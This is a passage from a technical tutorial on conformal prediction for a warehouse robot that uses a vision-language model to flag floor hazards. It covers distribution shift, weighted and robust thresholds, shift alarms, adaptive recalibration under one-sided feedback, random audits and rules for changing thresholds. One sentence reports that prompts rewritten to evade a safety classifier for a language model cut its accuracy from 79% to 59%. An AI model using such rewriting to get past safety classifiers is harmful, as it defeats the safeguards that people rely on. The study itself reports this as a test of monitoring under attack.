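Images let the method slow the robot down only where necessary, instead of having to treat all floors as potentially slippery. The robot reached all its goals without a collision in all 120 planning trials, compared with 12 of 120 without calibration.

The guarantee covers a single step of 0.05 seconds, so it doesn't cover these full trials. A 14-minute run has 16,800 steps, so using the union bound to keep the chance of an error during the run within 1% would require an error rate of about 0.00006% per step. The warehouse team would do better to score each calibration run by its largest dynamics error and use those scores to set $w$.

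The simulator also supplied correct labels for the ground. If a VLM supplied them, the team would have to calibrate with the VLM's own labels, so that the "dry floor" group included puddles the VLM mistook for dry concrete. Even then, if only 2% of the floor in that group were wet, a 90% threshold could exclude every slide on water and still meet its target. The robot would then enter the puddle with no constraint and too short a braking distance.

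## When the deployment site differs from the calibration data

All these bounds assume that the calibration cases and the cases the robot meets in use are exchangeable. Suppose the company moves the robot to a second warehouse, where 20% of hazardous scenes are of a kind that the calibration set never contained, such as puddles on metal grating. The robot misses 60% of these and, as planned, 5% of the rest. Its overall miss rate is

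$$0.2\times0.60+0.8\times0.05=0.16.$$

The team believes its miss rate is 5%, but it is 16%. A new threshold that caught every familiar hazard, but no more of the grating puddles than the current one, would still leave the miss rate at 12%.

### How the scenes change

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of calibration and those of use, and a new building almost guarantees it. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) cites a study in which researchers rebuilt the test sets of two standard image benchmarks by following the original procedures. Published models lost 3–15% of their accuracy on one and more than 11% on the other. A warehouse with different floors, lamps and signs probably differs more from the calibration site than the rebuilt test sets did from the originals.

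Lighting in the original building can also change, for example when the winter sun is low or a lamp fails. Even when nothing changes, the calibration set may miss rare hazards. A hazard type that makes up 1% of hazardous scenes has a 37% chance of being absent from a calibration set of 100 such scenes.

A vendor's unannounced model update can invalidate the calibrated threshold even if it makes the model more accurate. Suppose the robot imposes a constraint at any probability above 17%, and the old model gave faint puddles 20%. If the new model's probabilities are closer to 0 and 1, and it gives faint puddles 3%, the robot will start driving through them. The team can detect such changes by sending the model the same reference images every day and comparing the probabilities.

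Changing the prompt has similar effects. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, calibrated three VLMs with 250 possible labels and then added 750 that were never correct. When the score was one minus the label's probability, coverage fell from 90% to about 78–80%, because the new labels lowered the probabilities of the true ones. With the adaptive score, which adds up the probabilities of the most likely labels, coverage fell by at most 3.7 percentage points.

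The robot can also cause the shift itself. A stricter filter makes the robot avoid more of the floor, so it sees puddles from farther away and at a shallower angle than during calibration. If the VLM gives puddles lower probabilities from those viewpoints, the stricter filter leads to more misses. *Perceive With Confidence* calls this closed-loop distribution shift and criticises earlier guarantees that ignore it.

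Conditions can also change during a run. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) likens a robot's observations to a time series whose distribution drifts. Methods that update the threshold during use can adapt to the drift, but they guarantee coverage only on average over many steps, not at each step.

### Reweighting the calibration scenes

If the new site has the same kinds of scenes in different proportions, engineers can give more weight to the calibration scenes that resemble it. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, do this with the likelihood ratio $w(x)$, which is how many times more common image $x$ is at the new site than in the calibration data. For a new image $x$, calibration score $i$ gets the weight

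$$p_i=\frac{w(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}w(X_j)+w(x)}.$$

The new image's share of the weight, $w(x)$ divided by the same total, goes to an infinite score. The threshold is the smallest score at which the accumulated weight reaches $1-\alpha$. Coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ if a given image has the same chance of showing a hazard at both sites.

Suppose 90 of 100 calibration scenes come from the day shift and 10 from the night shift, but the new site runs both shifts equally. Each day scene gets a ratio of $0.5/0.9=0.56$ and each night scene $0.5/0.1=5$. A common estimate of how many unweighted scenes would be as informative is

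$$\hat n=\frac{\left(\sum_i w(X_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(X_i)^2}=\frac{100^2}{278}=36.$$

The 100 labelled scenes therefore have an effective sample size of about 36. The problem is worse at night, because the new scene itself carries 5/105, or 4.8%, of the total weight. With a 5% error target, the threshold for a night scene is the largest of the 100 scores, and with any target below 4.8% it is infinite.

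A guarantee for one particular calibration set can require more calibration data. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the ratio of deployment density to calibration density is about 21 in one rare region and 0.99 elsewhere. Under bounds that scale with the largest ratio, the calibration set counts as 21 times smaller, although its effective sample size falls by less than a quarter.

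Engineers usually don't know the ratio, but they can estimate it without labels by training a classifier to tell calibration images from images taken at the new site. If the classifier gives an image a probability $p$ of coming from the new site, the estimated ratio is proportional to $p/(1-p)$. Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on noise measurements of aircraft wing sections, with a target coverage of 90%. Under a deliberate shift, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of cases, weighting by the true ratio covered 90.8%, and weighting by estimated ratios covered 91.0%. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows that, in large samples, a ratio estimated partly from the calibration inputs can give less variable results than the true ratio.

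The wing data had only five variables, though. A classifier that sees whole images can probably tell two warehouses apart perfectly by wall colour, which would make the estimated ratios useless. If the sites differ only in how much they operate at night, and night scenes look alike at both, the team can compute the ratio from the time of day alone.

No weighting can help with puddles on metal grating, because the calibration set has no examples of them. Weighting also fails if the same image has a different likely explanation at each site, such as when a shiny patch is usually polish in one warehouse and water in the other.

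Sometimes hazards at the deployment site look the same as in the calibration data, and only their frequencies differ. This is called label shift, and Angelopoulos and colleagues handle it with weights based on the labels. A team that sets a separate threshold for each hazard type doesn't need these weights, because each threshold depends only on scenes that contain that hazard.

### How much coverage a shift can cost

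Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, limit the damage from a shift that nobody has corrected. They measure the shift by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Let $d_i$ be this distance between calibration scene $i$ and the new scene, and let $w_i$ be a weight between 0 and 1 that the team fixes in advance. If the scenes are independent,

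$$P\big(Y\in C(X)\big)\;\ge\;1-\alpha-\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(2d_i-d_i^2)}{1+\sum_i w_i}.$$

In the second warehouse, a fifth of the scenes are entirely new and the rest are unchanged, so $d_i=0.2$. With equal weights, the possible loss of coverage is about 36 percentage points, so the guarantee only limits the miss rate to 41%, while the true rate is 16%. Barber and colleagues prove a tighter version that compares nonconformity scores instead of images. If the new scenes' scores differ from the others only in how often they exceed the threshold, the distance is $0.2\times(0.60-0.05)=0.11$ and the possible loss falls to 21 points. But the team would need labelled scenes from the new site to check this.

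The weights are useful when conditions drift gradually. In an experiment on Australian electricity use, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while a version that gave recent data more weight stayed close to the target. However, if each scene counts 1% less than the next newer one, the weights never add up to more than 99, so a target error rate of 1% or lower gives an infinite threshold no matter how many scenes the team has labelled. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends this approach to average losses, such as the share of a hazard left uncovered.

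### Thresholds that allow for a shift in advance

Robust methods choose a threshold that works for every distribution within a set distance of the calibration data. Cauchois and colleagues show that this is an ordinary conformal threshold at a higher level $\beta$. One of their distances, $\rho$, is half the average of $(w(x)-1)^2$ over the calibration distribution. For this distance, $\beta$ solves

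$$\beta-\sqrt{2\rho\,\beta(1-\beta)}=1-\alpha.$$

The change from 10% to 50% night scenes has $\rho=0.89$. For 95% coverage, the team would need a threshold at the 99.87% level, and setting an ordinary conformal threshold at that level takes about 750 calibration scenes. The level is this high because the threshold also protects against shifts of the same size towards whichever scenes the VLM scores worst, whereas weighting corrects only for the known change.

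*Conformal Predictive Programming for Chance Constrained Optimization* (2024) suggests a similar correction when the calibration data come from a simulator. Like weighting, this correction can't handle scenes that could not have appeared in the calibration data.

Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, remove this restriction. They allow every score to change by up to $\varepsilon$ and a share $\rho$ of cases to change arbitrarily. The robust threshold is

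$$\hat q_{\text{robust}}=\text{Quantile}(1-\alpha+\rho)+\varepsilon.$$

With 100 calibration scenes, a target miss rate of $\alpha=5\%$ and $\rho=2\%$, the team uses the 98th smallest score instead of the 96th, then adds $\varepsilon$ to it. Adding $\varepsilon=0.05$ lowers a cut-off of 17% to 12%. Once $\rho$ reaches $\alpha$, no finite threshold can guarantee the target miss rate. In the second warehouse $\rho$ is 20%, so the old threshold guarantees only a miss rate of at most 25%.

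### An audit of VLMs under shift

Sharma and Dutta measured the effect of ignoring the shift. They tested CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, three VLMs that score how well an image matches each label in a list. They calibrated each model on half of 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes, with a 90% target, and averaged the results over ten random splits. They then tested the same thresholds on other image collections.

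With the adaptive score, average coverage on sketches of the same classes was about 86% for all three models. On photographs chosen because they fool image classifiers, it ranged from 65% to 82%. Coverage was lower with the simpler score, one minus the label's probability, at 77–84% on sketches and 29–45% on the misleading photographs. Fillioux and colleagues found that the adaptive score kept its average coverage in several realistic scenarios, and it came fairly close to doing so on the sketches.

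Some classes fell much further short of 90% coverage than the average did. Coverage measured below 70% in 10–12% of classes and was zero in the worst. With 50 sketches per class, almost none would measure below 70% if every class had 90% coverage. The prediction set nearly always contained the true class when the model's top answer was right, but only 65–75% of the time when it was wrong.

Sharma and Dutta could not identify the failing classes from the photographs. Across classes, coverage on sketches had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with accuracy on sketches. Its correlation with coverage, accuracy or confidence on photographs was only 0.06–0.19. They tried several repairs, including Conf-OT, a method that uses unlabelled sketches to realign the scores. For CLIP, the results were:

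| Method | Average coverage | Worst class | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold from photographs | 86.2% | 0% | 26.7 |
| A threshold per class from photographs | 87.3% | 0% | 45.3 |
| A threshold per group of similar classes | 83.0% | 0% | 29.6 |
| Conf-OT | 89.8% | 0% | 27.9 |
| A threshold per class from labelled sketches | 91.1% | 75% | 39.2 |

Setting the target coverage to 99.9% raised the worst class's coverage to only 31%, and the sets averaged 453 labels. Larger models were more accurate, but 10–13% of their classes still had coverage below 70%. CLIP reached 88% coverage on the 47% of sketches whose sets had at most five labels, but a robot that acted only on those would leave the other 53%, which were harder, to a person.

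Labels from the new domain helped most, but Sharma and Dutta present even the resulting 75% worst-class coverage as a shortfall. With so few test images per class, chance alone could make the worst of 1,000 classes look that bad. Chance alone could also produce the 50–55% worst-class coverage in their test with only 15 labels per class. If each class's threshold is the largest of its 15 scores, true coverage averages 94%, but the lowest of 1,000 classes would have about 61%. With only three classes, the lowest would average about 89%.

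### From image classes to hazards

A warehouse robot with three hazard types therefore needs far fewer labels than this audit suggests. Fifteen scenes of each type would support a 10% error target, although a 1% target still requires 99 of each. The warning about averages applies fully, since a drop in the average from 90% to 86% would hardly worry anyone but could mean that the robot no longer recognises one kind of hazard. The finding that data from the old site don't show which kind also applies.

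The audit's numbers don't transfer to robot constraints. Sketches differ from photographs more than one warehouse differs from another. Each image also had exactly one correct label from a fixed list, so the models didn't write their own answers or draw regions on a map. In one respect the audit was too easy, because every class appeared in the calibration data, unlike the puddles on grating.

A test on blurred photographs of cars is closer to the situation of a robot with a dirty lens. As the blur increased from none to the third of five levels, CLIP's average coverage stayed at about 90%, but the lowest coverage for any of the 196 car models fell from 18% to 9%. The average prediction set grew from 3.3 to 8.8 car models. A robot can measure set size without labels, so a sudden rise is a useful warning.

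Calibrating on harder data can also help. A threshold calibrated on sketches gave about 93% coverage on ordinary photographs, though in the audit this approach restored only average coverage. A company could calibrate in its darkest warehouse and use the threshold in brighter ones, but it would have to know that the brighter ones are easier.

### Alarms that need no labels

A more systematic alarm uses conformal p-values. The engineers choose a strangeness score that needs only the image, such as the size of its prediction set or its distance from a separate collection of images from the old site. If $a_i$ is the score of calibration image $i$ and $a_t$ is that of the new image, then

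$$p_t=\frac{1+\#\{i:a_i\ge a_t\}}{n+1}.$$

If the images are exchangeable, on average at most 5% of p-values are 0.05 or lower, so a sustained excess of small p-values indicates a shift. The calibration images must include scenes without hazards in their usual proportion, because the robot can't tell which new scenes are hazardous.

Gupta (2026), in *How VLAs Fail Differently*, accumulates this evidence with a cumulative sum:

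$$S_t=\max\big(0,\;S_{t-1}+\mathbf{1}[p_t<\alpha]-\alpha\big).$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[p_t<\alpha]$ is 1 when the p-value $p_t$ is below $\alpha$ and 0 otherwise, and the alarm sounds when $S_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. Gupta applies this alarm to the motor commands of simulated robots but doesn't report how quickly it detects a shift.

Suppose that $\alpha=0.05$, $h=3$, and half of the unfamiliar scenes in the second warehouse get a small p-value, compared with 5% of the familiar ones. If 20% of all scenes are unfamiliar, 14% of p-values are small, and the alarm takes about 35 independent scenes on average. But without any shift, the sum has no tendency to fall, so there is a false alarm about every 240 scenes. Subtracting 0.10 at each step instead of 0.05 increases the interval between false alarms to about 1,500 scenes, but it also lengthens the detection delay to about 55.

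A test martingale instead limits the chance of ever giving a false alarm, by Ville's inequality. A gambler starts with one euro and bets that p-values will be small, at odds that would be fair if the scenes were exchangeable. The team sounds the alarm if the gambler's money reaches 100 euros. Without a shift, the chance of that ever happening is at most 1%. The proof requires p-values that compare each scene with all earlier ones, including those from the new site. Barber and colleagues cite work by Vovk on such tests and by Volkhonskiy and colleagues on using them to detect changes.

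With the best bets for the same shift, the gambler would reach 100 euros after about 80 scenes. If the shift came after 100 normal scenes, the gambler would already have lost almost everything, and the alarm would take about 150 scenes. It could take even longer, because as unfamiliar scenes join the comparison, later ones start to look normal.

All these alarms detect unusual inputs, not missed hazards. Repainted walls can set them off even if the VLM recognises puddles as well as before. Clear water that looks like dry concrete may never set them off, and a single open hatch won't either. Gupta warns that monitoring a robot's movements can't reveal a valid-looking motion towards the wrong target, and driving smoothly through a puddle is that kind of motion. As in calibration, the team should use only one frame per encounter for these alarms.

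### When to void the guarantee

Because alarms are slow and miss some shifts, the team should not wait for one when it already knows that something has changed. A workable rule is to treat the guarantee as void as soon as any of these happens:

- Someone changes the model, prompt, list of hazards, camera or safety filter.
- The robot enters a building, zone or shift from which the team has no calibration scenes.
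- The model's probabilities for the reference images change by more than the threshold's allowance $\varepsilon$.
- The cumulative sum passes its limit.

The conservative limits that then apply can't depend on the VLM finding every hazard. The robot could keep to routes that a person has walked that shift, at no more than 0.25 metres per second, with a laser scanner to detect physical obstacles. Driving slowly is not enough, because the robot would still drive through water it hasn't recognised. It should still obey the VLM's constraints but shouldn't treat their absence as evidence that the floor is safe.

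The team can lift these restrictions after testing the frozen system on randomly sampled, labelled scenes from the new conditions. As before, a 5% limit on the miss rate requires 59 hazardous scenes without a miss. At the second warehouse's true miss rate of 16%, the robot would have about a 0.003% chance of passing. Each hazard type with a separate limit needs its own 59 scenes.

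## Recalibrating in use when most errors go unseen

After requalifying the robot at the second warehouse, the team still has to keep the threshold right as the floors, lighting and work change. Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the threshold after each case, based on whether the prediction set contained the truth. Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced the method in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* for settings where someone learns about every error, which is rarely the case for missed hazards.

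### The update rule

Let $\alpha$ be the target error rate and $\alpha_t$ the error level that the robot uses to set its threshold for case $t$. Let $\text{err}_t$ be 1 if the prediction set missed the truth and 0 otherwise. The level for the next case is

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\text{err}_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size. In the warehouse, each case is a hazardous scene and each error is a missed hazard. With $\alpha=5\%$ and $\gamma=0.01$, a miss lowers the level by 0.95 percentage points and a catch raises it by 0.05, so 19 catches cancel one miss. With 1,000 calibration scores, five scenes might go like this:

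| Scene | Level used | Position of the threshold | Outcome | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00% | 951st | caught | 5.05% |
| 2 | 5.05% | 951st | caught | 5.10% |
| 3 | 5.10% | 950th | missed | 4.15% |
| 4 | 4.15% | 960th | caught | 4.20% |
| 5 | 4.20% | 959th | caught | 4.25% |

After the miss, the threshold moves up ten places, so the robot imposes constraints at lower probabilities.

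The error rate converges to the target without assuming exchangeability or anything else about the data. If the level drops below zero, the robot imposes every constraint on its list. It then can't miss a listed hazard, so the level rises again and never falls below $-\gamma$. After any number of scenes, the level has dropped by $\gamma$ times the number of misses in excess of the 5% target. Starting from 5%, the excess can never exceed $(0.05+0.01)/0.01=6$ misses, or at most 56 misses in 1,000 hazardous scenes. Gibbs and Candès give a looser, two-sided bound that also limits how far the error rate can fall below the target.

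This guarantee doesn't make any particular run safe. If the level starts at 5%, the robot could miss six hazards in a row in a single run before the level dropped below zero. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the guarantee weaker than the standard one because coverage holds only on average over the stream of data.

A larger $\gamma$ makes the threshold adapt faster to a shift but also makes it less stable. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 to predict stock market volatility with a 90% coverage target. They examined 12 stocks and presented four on which a fixed level clearly failed. On these, the adaptive method's coverage over rolling two-year windows stayed within the range expected from chance. Each day's volatility could be observed whether or not the forecast was right, so the method received feedback on every forecast.

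### Why the rule loosens the wrong way

A spurious constraint delays a delivery, and someone complains. A missed hazard often leaves no trace. If staff notice only one miss in five, the observed miss rate is a fifth of the true one, and the rule stops adjusting only when

$$0.2\times\text{true miss rate}=5\%,$$

which means a true rate of 25%. Suppose the true miss rate matches the working level and starts at 5%. The rule sees a rate of 1% and loosens the threshold. With $\gamma=0.01$, the true rate reaches about 18% after 500 hazardous scenes and 22% after 1,000, while the dashboard still shows a rate below the target. If staff noticed only one miss in 25, the observed rate could never exceed 4%, so the rule would keep loosening until the robot imposed no constraints at all.

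Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, prove a general bound on this kind of damage. Its main term is the number of misses reported as catches minus the number of catches reported as misses, divided by the number of cases. At a 25% miss rate, 1,000 hazardous scenes contain 250 misses, of which staff fail to report 200. The main term is then 20 percentage points, which equals the gap between the reported miss rate of 5% and the true rate of 25%. Another term allows up to one more point for drift in the threshold.

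In the paper's example, an image classifier with a 10% error target, reports are wrong at random in both directions. Since catches are much more common than misses, most wrong reports record a catch as a miss, and the prediction sets become too large. If 5% of reports were wrong, the true miss rate would settle at about 5.6% instead of 10%. In the warehouse, nearly all the errors are misses recorded as catches, so the robot becomes less cautious. One of the paper's remedies discards impossible reports, such as a miss when the prediction set contained every possible answer. This wouldn't help with an unreported puddle, which normally looks like a success.

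*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) studies a setting where the learner sees the true label only if it is in the prediction set. The learner is told whether the set contained the true label, so a missing label always indicates an error. In a warehouse, a missing hazard report is ambiguous, because the floor may simply have been clear.

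### Random audits

The most direct remedy is to inspect a random sample of the floor the robot has just assessed. Before each encounter, software draws a random number to decide whether an inspector will check it, without using the VLM's answer or any report from staff. If the audit probability is $p_t$, and $\text{obs}_t$ is 1 for an audited encounter and 0 otherwise, the update becomes

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,\frac{\text{obs}_t}{p_t}\,(\alpha-\text{err}_t).$$

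*Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (2025) gives this rule and notes that it achieves the target coverage in expectation over the long run. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) traces the weighting to the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, a standard tool for missing data. An encounter with a one-in-ten chance of an audit counts ten times if the inspector checks it, so the average update is the same as if the inspector had checked every encounter.

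The weights also make each update larger. With $\gamma=0.01$ and $p=10\%$, a single audited miss would lower the level by 9.5 percentage points, from 5% to below zero, and the robot would impose every constraint. Reducing $\gamma$ to 0.001 cuts the drop to 0.95 points, but the rule then adapts more slowly. By the same argument as before, the upper bound on the expected number of excess misses rises from six to about 60.

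Audit probabilities can vary as long as the team records them and none is zero. Suppose an inspector checks half of the encounters in which the VLM was close to imposing a constraint and 5% of the others, and finds six misses in the first group and three in the second. The estimated total is

$$\frac{6}{0.5}+\frac{3}{0.05}=72\text{ misses}.$$

Without the weights, most misses would look like borderline cases, but an estimated 60 of the 72 were hazards that the VLM gave a low probability. Weighting cannot account for misses on the night shift if nobody audits it.

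Audits take a lot of work when hazards are rare. If 2% of encounters are hazardous, an inspector has to check about 1,000 encounters to see 20 hazards, and at a 5% miss rate the robot would miss only about one of them. The inspector also has to arrive before a puddle dries or a cleaner removes it.

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where audits are the only source of labels. In each round, its method either issues a prediction set or obtains the true label, never both. A label shows how every candidate threshold would have performed in that round, so the method can favour thresholds that give small sets containing the true label.

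Over $T$ rounds with $|M|$ candidate thresholds, it asks for a label in a fraction $T^{-1/3}$ of rounds, and its expected coverage is at least

$$\beta-\frac{2\sqrt{\ln|M|}+1}{T^{1/3}},$$

where the user chooses $\beta$. With 32 thresholds, 8,000 rounds and $\beta=95\%$, the method asks for labels in 5% of rounds but guarantees only 71% coverage. With a million rounds, it asks in 1% and guarantees 90%. These figures count every label request as a failure, so coverage of the sets it does issue is somewhat higher.

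Skalse and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that sorts prompts to a language model into one safe and 13 unsafe categories. Rewriting the prompts to evade detection cut the classifier's accuracy from 79% to 59%. The method used labels from about 5% of rounds. It needed larger prediction sets than adaptive conformal inference, which used every label, but they describe the difference as surprisingly small. Their proof assumes that the method's choices don't affect which cases come next. A robot breaks this assumption because its threshold affects where it drives and what its camera records.

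### Labels that arrive late

An incident review may establish days later that a fallen box was the result of wheels slipping on water. The team should save the image, the VLM's scores and the threshold used, and update the threshold when the review is complete. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, analyse a rule that adjusts the threshold $r_t$ directly:

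$$r_{t+1}=r_t+\eta\sum_{i:\,i+d_i=t}(L_i-\alpha).$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss in case $i$ (1 for a miss), $d_i$ is the delay before its label arrives, and $\eta$ is the step size. If no delay exceeds $d_{\max}$, the average loss over $T$ cases differs from the target by at most

$$\frac{B}{\eta T}+\frac{d_{\max}+1}{T},$$

where $B$ is the largest possible score. With a maximum delay of 200 hazardous scenes, the second term is 20 percentage points after 1,000 scenes and 2 points after 10,000. If the miss rate rises to 25%, the robot will miss about 50 hazards before the first label from the new conditions arrives.

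A team may also be unable to keep every case open until its label arrives. Wang and Simeone's method randomly decides which cases to track and for how long, then weights the labels it receives to compensate for the ones it loses. Ignoring constant factors, their bound on the deviation shrinks as $(d_{\max}/T)^{K/(K+1)}$ when the team can track $K$ cases at once. For a maximum delay of 200 and 10,000 scenes, this is 14% with one open case, 4.4% with four and 2% with no limit, so a few open cases can provide most of the benefit of tracking them all.

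This works only if the team decides which cases to track without knowing how they turned out. A puddle that goes unnoticed doesn't lead to an incident review, so reviews remain one-sided however long the team waits. If one miss in five led to a review, the team could multiply the number of reviewed misses by five to get the total number of misses. But it would need audits to estimate that share and to notice when it changed.

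### A second sensor or a closer view

The robot can also check its earlier answers as it gets closer. If the VLM treats a patch of floor four metres away as clear, a downward-facing moisture sensor can test the patch just before the wheels reach it. The software matches the two readings by map position and records a possible miss if the sensor detects water. The sensor checks only floor that the robot approaches, which is where missed hazards matter, so it provides no labels for floor that a spurious constraint keeps the robot away from.

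The sensor makes mistakes too, so its reading is only a partial label. Suppose it flags 180 of 10,000 patches that the VLM treated as clear. If it detects 80% of the puddles the VLM misses and wrongly flags 1% of dry patches, the true share of wet patches $x$ satisfies

$$0.80\,x+0.01\,(1-x)=0.018,$$

so $x$ is about 1.0%, or 101 missed puddles. The 80% has to come from puddles that the VLM missed, because the sensor may do worse on these than on puddles in general. If both have trouble with thin films of water and the true figure is 40%, there are about 205 missed puddles. A wet floor sensor also can't detect a coned-off aisle, so each hazard type needs its own check.

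Showing the same VLM a second image takes less effort, but its answer is a less reliable label because the model may repeat its error. A changed answer is still useful evidence. If the VLM treats the floor as clear from four metres away and then reports water from one metre, the team should count the first answer as a probable miss.

### A stronger model with human corrections

A larger model that is too slow to guide the robot can review recordings overnight. Its labels will contain errors, but the team can estimate their average effect from a small sample labelled by people. This is called prediction-powered inference. If $f(X)$ is the model's label for a case and $Y$ is the human label, the estimated miss rate is

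$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(X_i)+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(Y_j-f(X_j)\big).$$

The first term is the rate calculated from the model's labels on $N$ cases without human labels. The second corrects it using $n$ separate cases that have both model and human labels.

Suppose the model finds a missed hazard in 3% of 10,000 runs. People inspect the floor during another 500 randomly chosen runs and find a missed hazard in 20 of them. The model reports a missed hazard in 15 of those 500 runs and is correct in 13, so it fails to report seven and wrongly reports two. Adding the correction of $(20-15)/500$, or one percentage point, raises the estimate from 3% to 4%. The standard error is about 0.62 points, compared with 0.88 points for the human labels alone. Without the model's labels, it would take about 1,000 inspections to reach the same precision.

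The correction removes the model's average error, no matter how inaccurate the model is, if the inspected runs are a random sample of the same kind of runs and the inspectors are right. If the model is often wrong in both directions, the correction becomes noisy, and the estimate can be worse than one from human labels alone. As in calibration, people should inspect the floor itself rather than the recordings.

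### Adaptive methods in safety filters

Two 2026 studies use adaptive conformal inference in controllers that get feedback at every step. One, *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026), presents ACoFi. Like the filter by Tabbara and colleagues, ACoFi switches from the task controller to a learned safe controller when a value function predicts too little safety. After each action, it computes a new value from the next observation and counts an error if the prediction overestimated safety by more than the current margin. Frequent errors widen the margin, so the safe controller takes over sooner.

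They tested ACoFi on a simulated car that had to reach goals while avoiding obstacles, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps for each method:

| Method | Unsafe steps per run | Steps using the safe controller | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task controller alone | 287.2 | none | 5.92 |
| Fixed switching threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, 20% error target | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
| ACoFi, 10% error target | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

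With the 20% target, ACoFi used the safe controller slightly less often than the fixed threshold did but had about a quarter as many unsafe steps, so the improvement came from switching at better times. In a simpler simulation with random disturbances to the steering, it cut unsafe steps from 4.8 to 1.7 per run of about 600 steps.

However, the learned value function also determines which steps count as unsafe, so these figures are not collision counts. Huriot and colleagues call their guarantee soft and argue that it helps with real safety if errors in the value function tend to accompany real danger. That condition would fail for a puddle the VLM had missed. The prediction and the later value would both leave out the water, so they would agree and the system would record no error.

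The cost-aware method by Wu and colleagues needs a known function that measures, at every step, how far the system is inside or outside its limits. The method compares this measurement with its prediction. In one simulation where the system's behaviour changed suddenly, their controller recovered after a single violation, while standard adaptive conformal inference had ten over the same period. The method relies on measured violations to respond. If the warehouse robot measures its distance from the regions the VLM has drawn, a puddle the VLM missed has no region, so the robot measures no violation when it drives through the puddle.

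Both methods would suit the parts of the warehouse system where the robot can measure its errors. At every step, the robot can measure how far its movement departs from the filter's model, so it could use adaptive conformal inference to adjust the allowance $w$ for dynamics errors. It could also adapt the margin for a known forklift's position if a laser scanner keeps measuring that position. The robot has no such measurement for hazards that the VLM leaves out.

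### Rules for changing the threshold

Because the feedback is one-sided, the team should make it much easier to tighten the threshold, so that constraints are imposed at lower probabilities, than to loosen it. The team should tighten it as soon as a miss is confirmed, whether by an audit, an incident review or a supervisor stopping the robot. A shift alarm should trigger extra audits. Reports from staff aren't a random sample, so acting on them will make the robot more cautious than the target requires, but the team can loosen the threshold later if audits support it.

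A complaint about a spurious constraint should not lead to a looser threshold, because it gives no information about how many hazards the looser threshold would miss. Someone can instead inspect the floor and remove that constraint.

The team needs a random audit of hazards before it can loosen the threshold. Since it has saved the VLM's scores, it can calculate how many of the audited hazards a proposed threshold would have missed, without testing that threshold on the robot. In the example with 500 inspections, the estimated miss rate was 4%, but the upper limit at 95% confidence was about 5.0%, so the team could not justify loosening the threshold if its target were 5%.

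Repeated tests increase the chance of a mistake. If the team tests a slightly too loose threshold every month, with a 5% chance of wrongly approving it each time, the chance of approving it at least once in a year is 46%. To keep the yearly chance to 5%, each monthly test needs 107 audited hazards without a miss, instead of 59. At a hazard frequency of 2%, this takes about 5,350 random audits a month, so most teams could test a looser threshold only once or twice a year.

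The team should also set a minimum level of caution that automatic updates can't go below, such as the threshold from the last full calibration. In the update rule, this is a cap on $\alpha_t$. A cap of 5% would have stopped the drift towards a 25% miss rate, as long as the scenes themselves hadn't changed. The limit on excess misses still holds, because the cap can only make the robot more cautious than the rule requires. However, this extra caution may lead the robot to impose more spurious constraints.

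Every threshold change needs a log entry with the old and new values, the evidence, the person who approved it, the software versions and the audit probabilities in use. Without those probabilities, nobody can weight the audits correctly later. Changes should take effect between runs, so that each run has a single threshold. The team should also audit more often after loosening the threshold and restore the old one if the miss rate rises.
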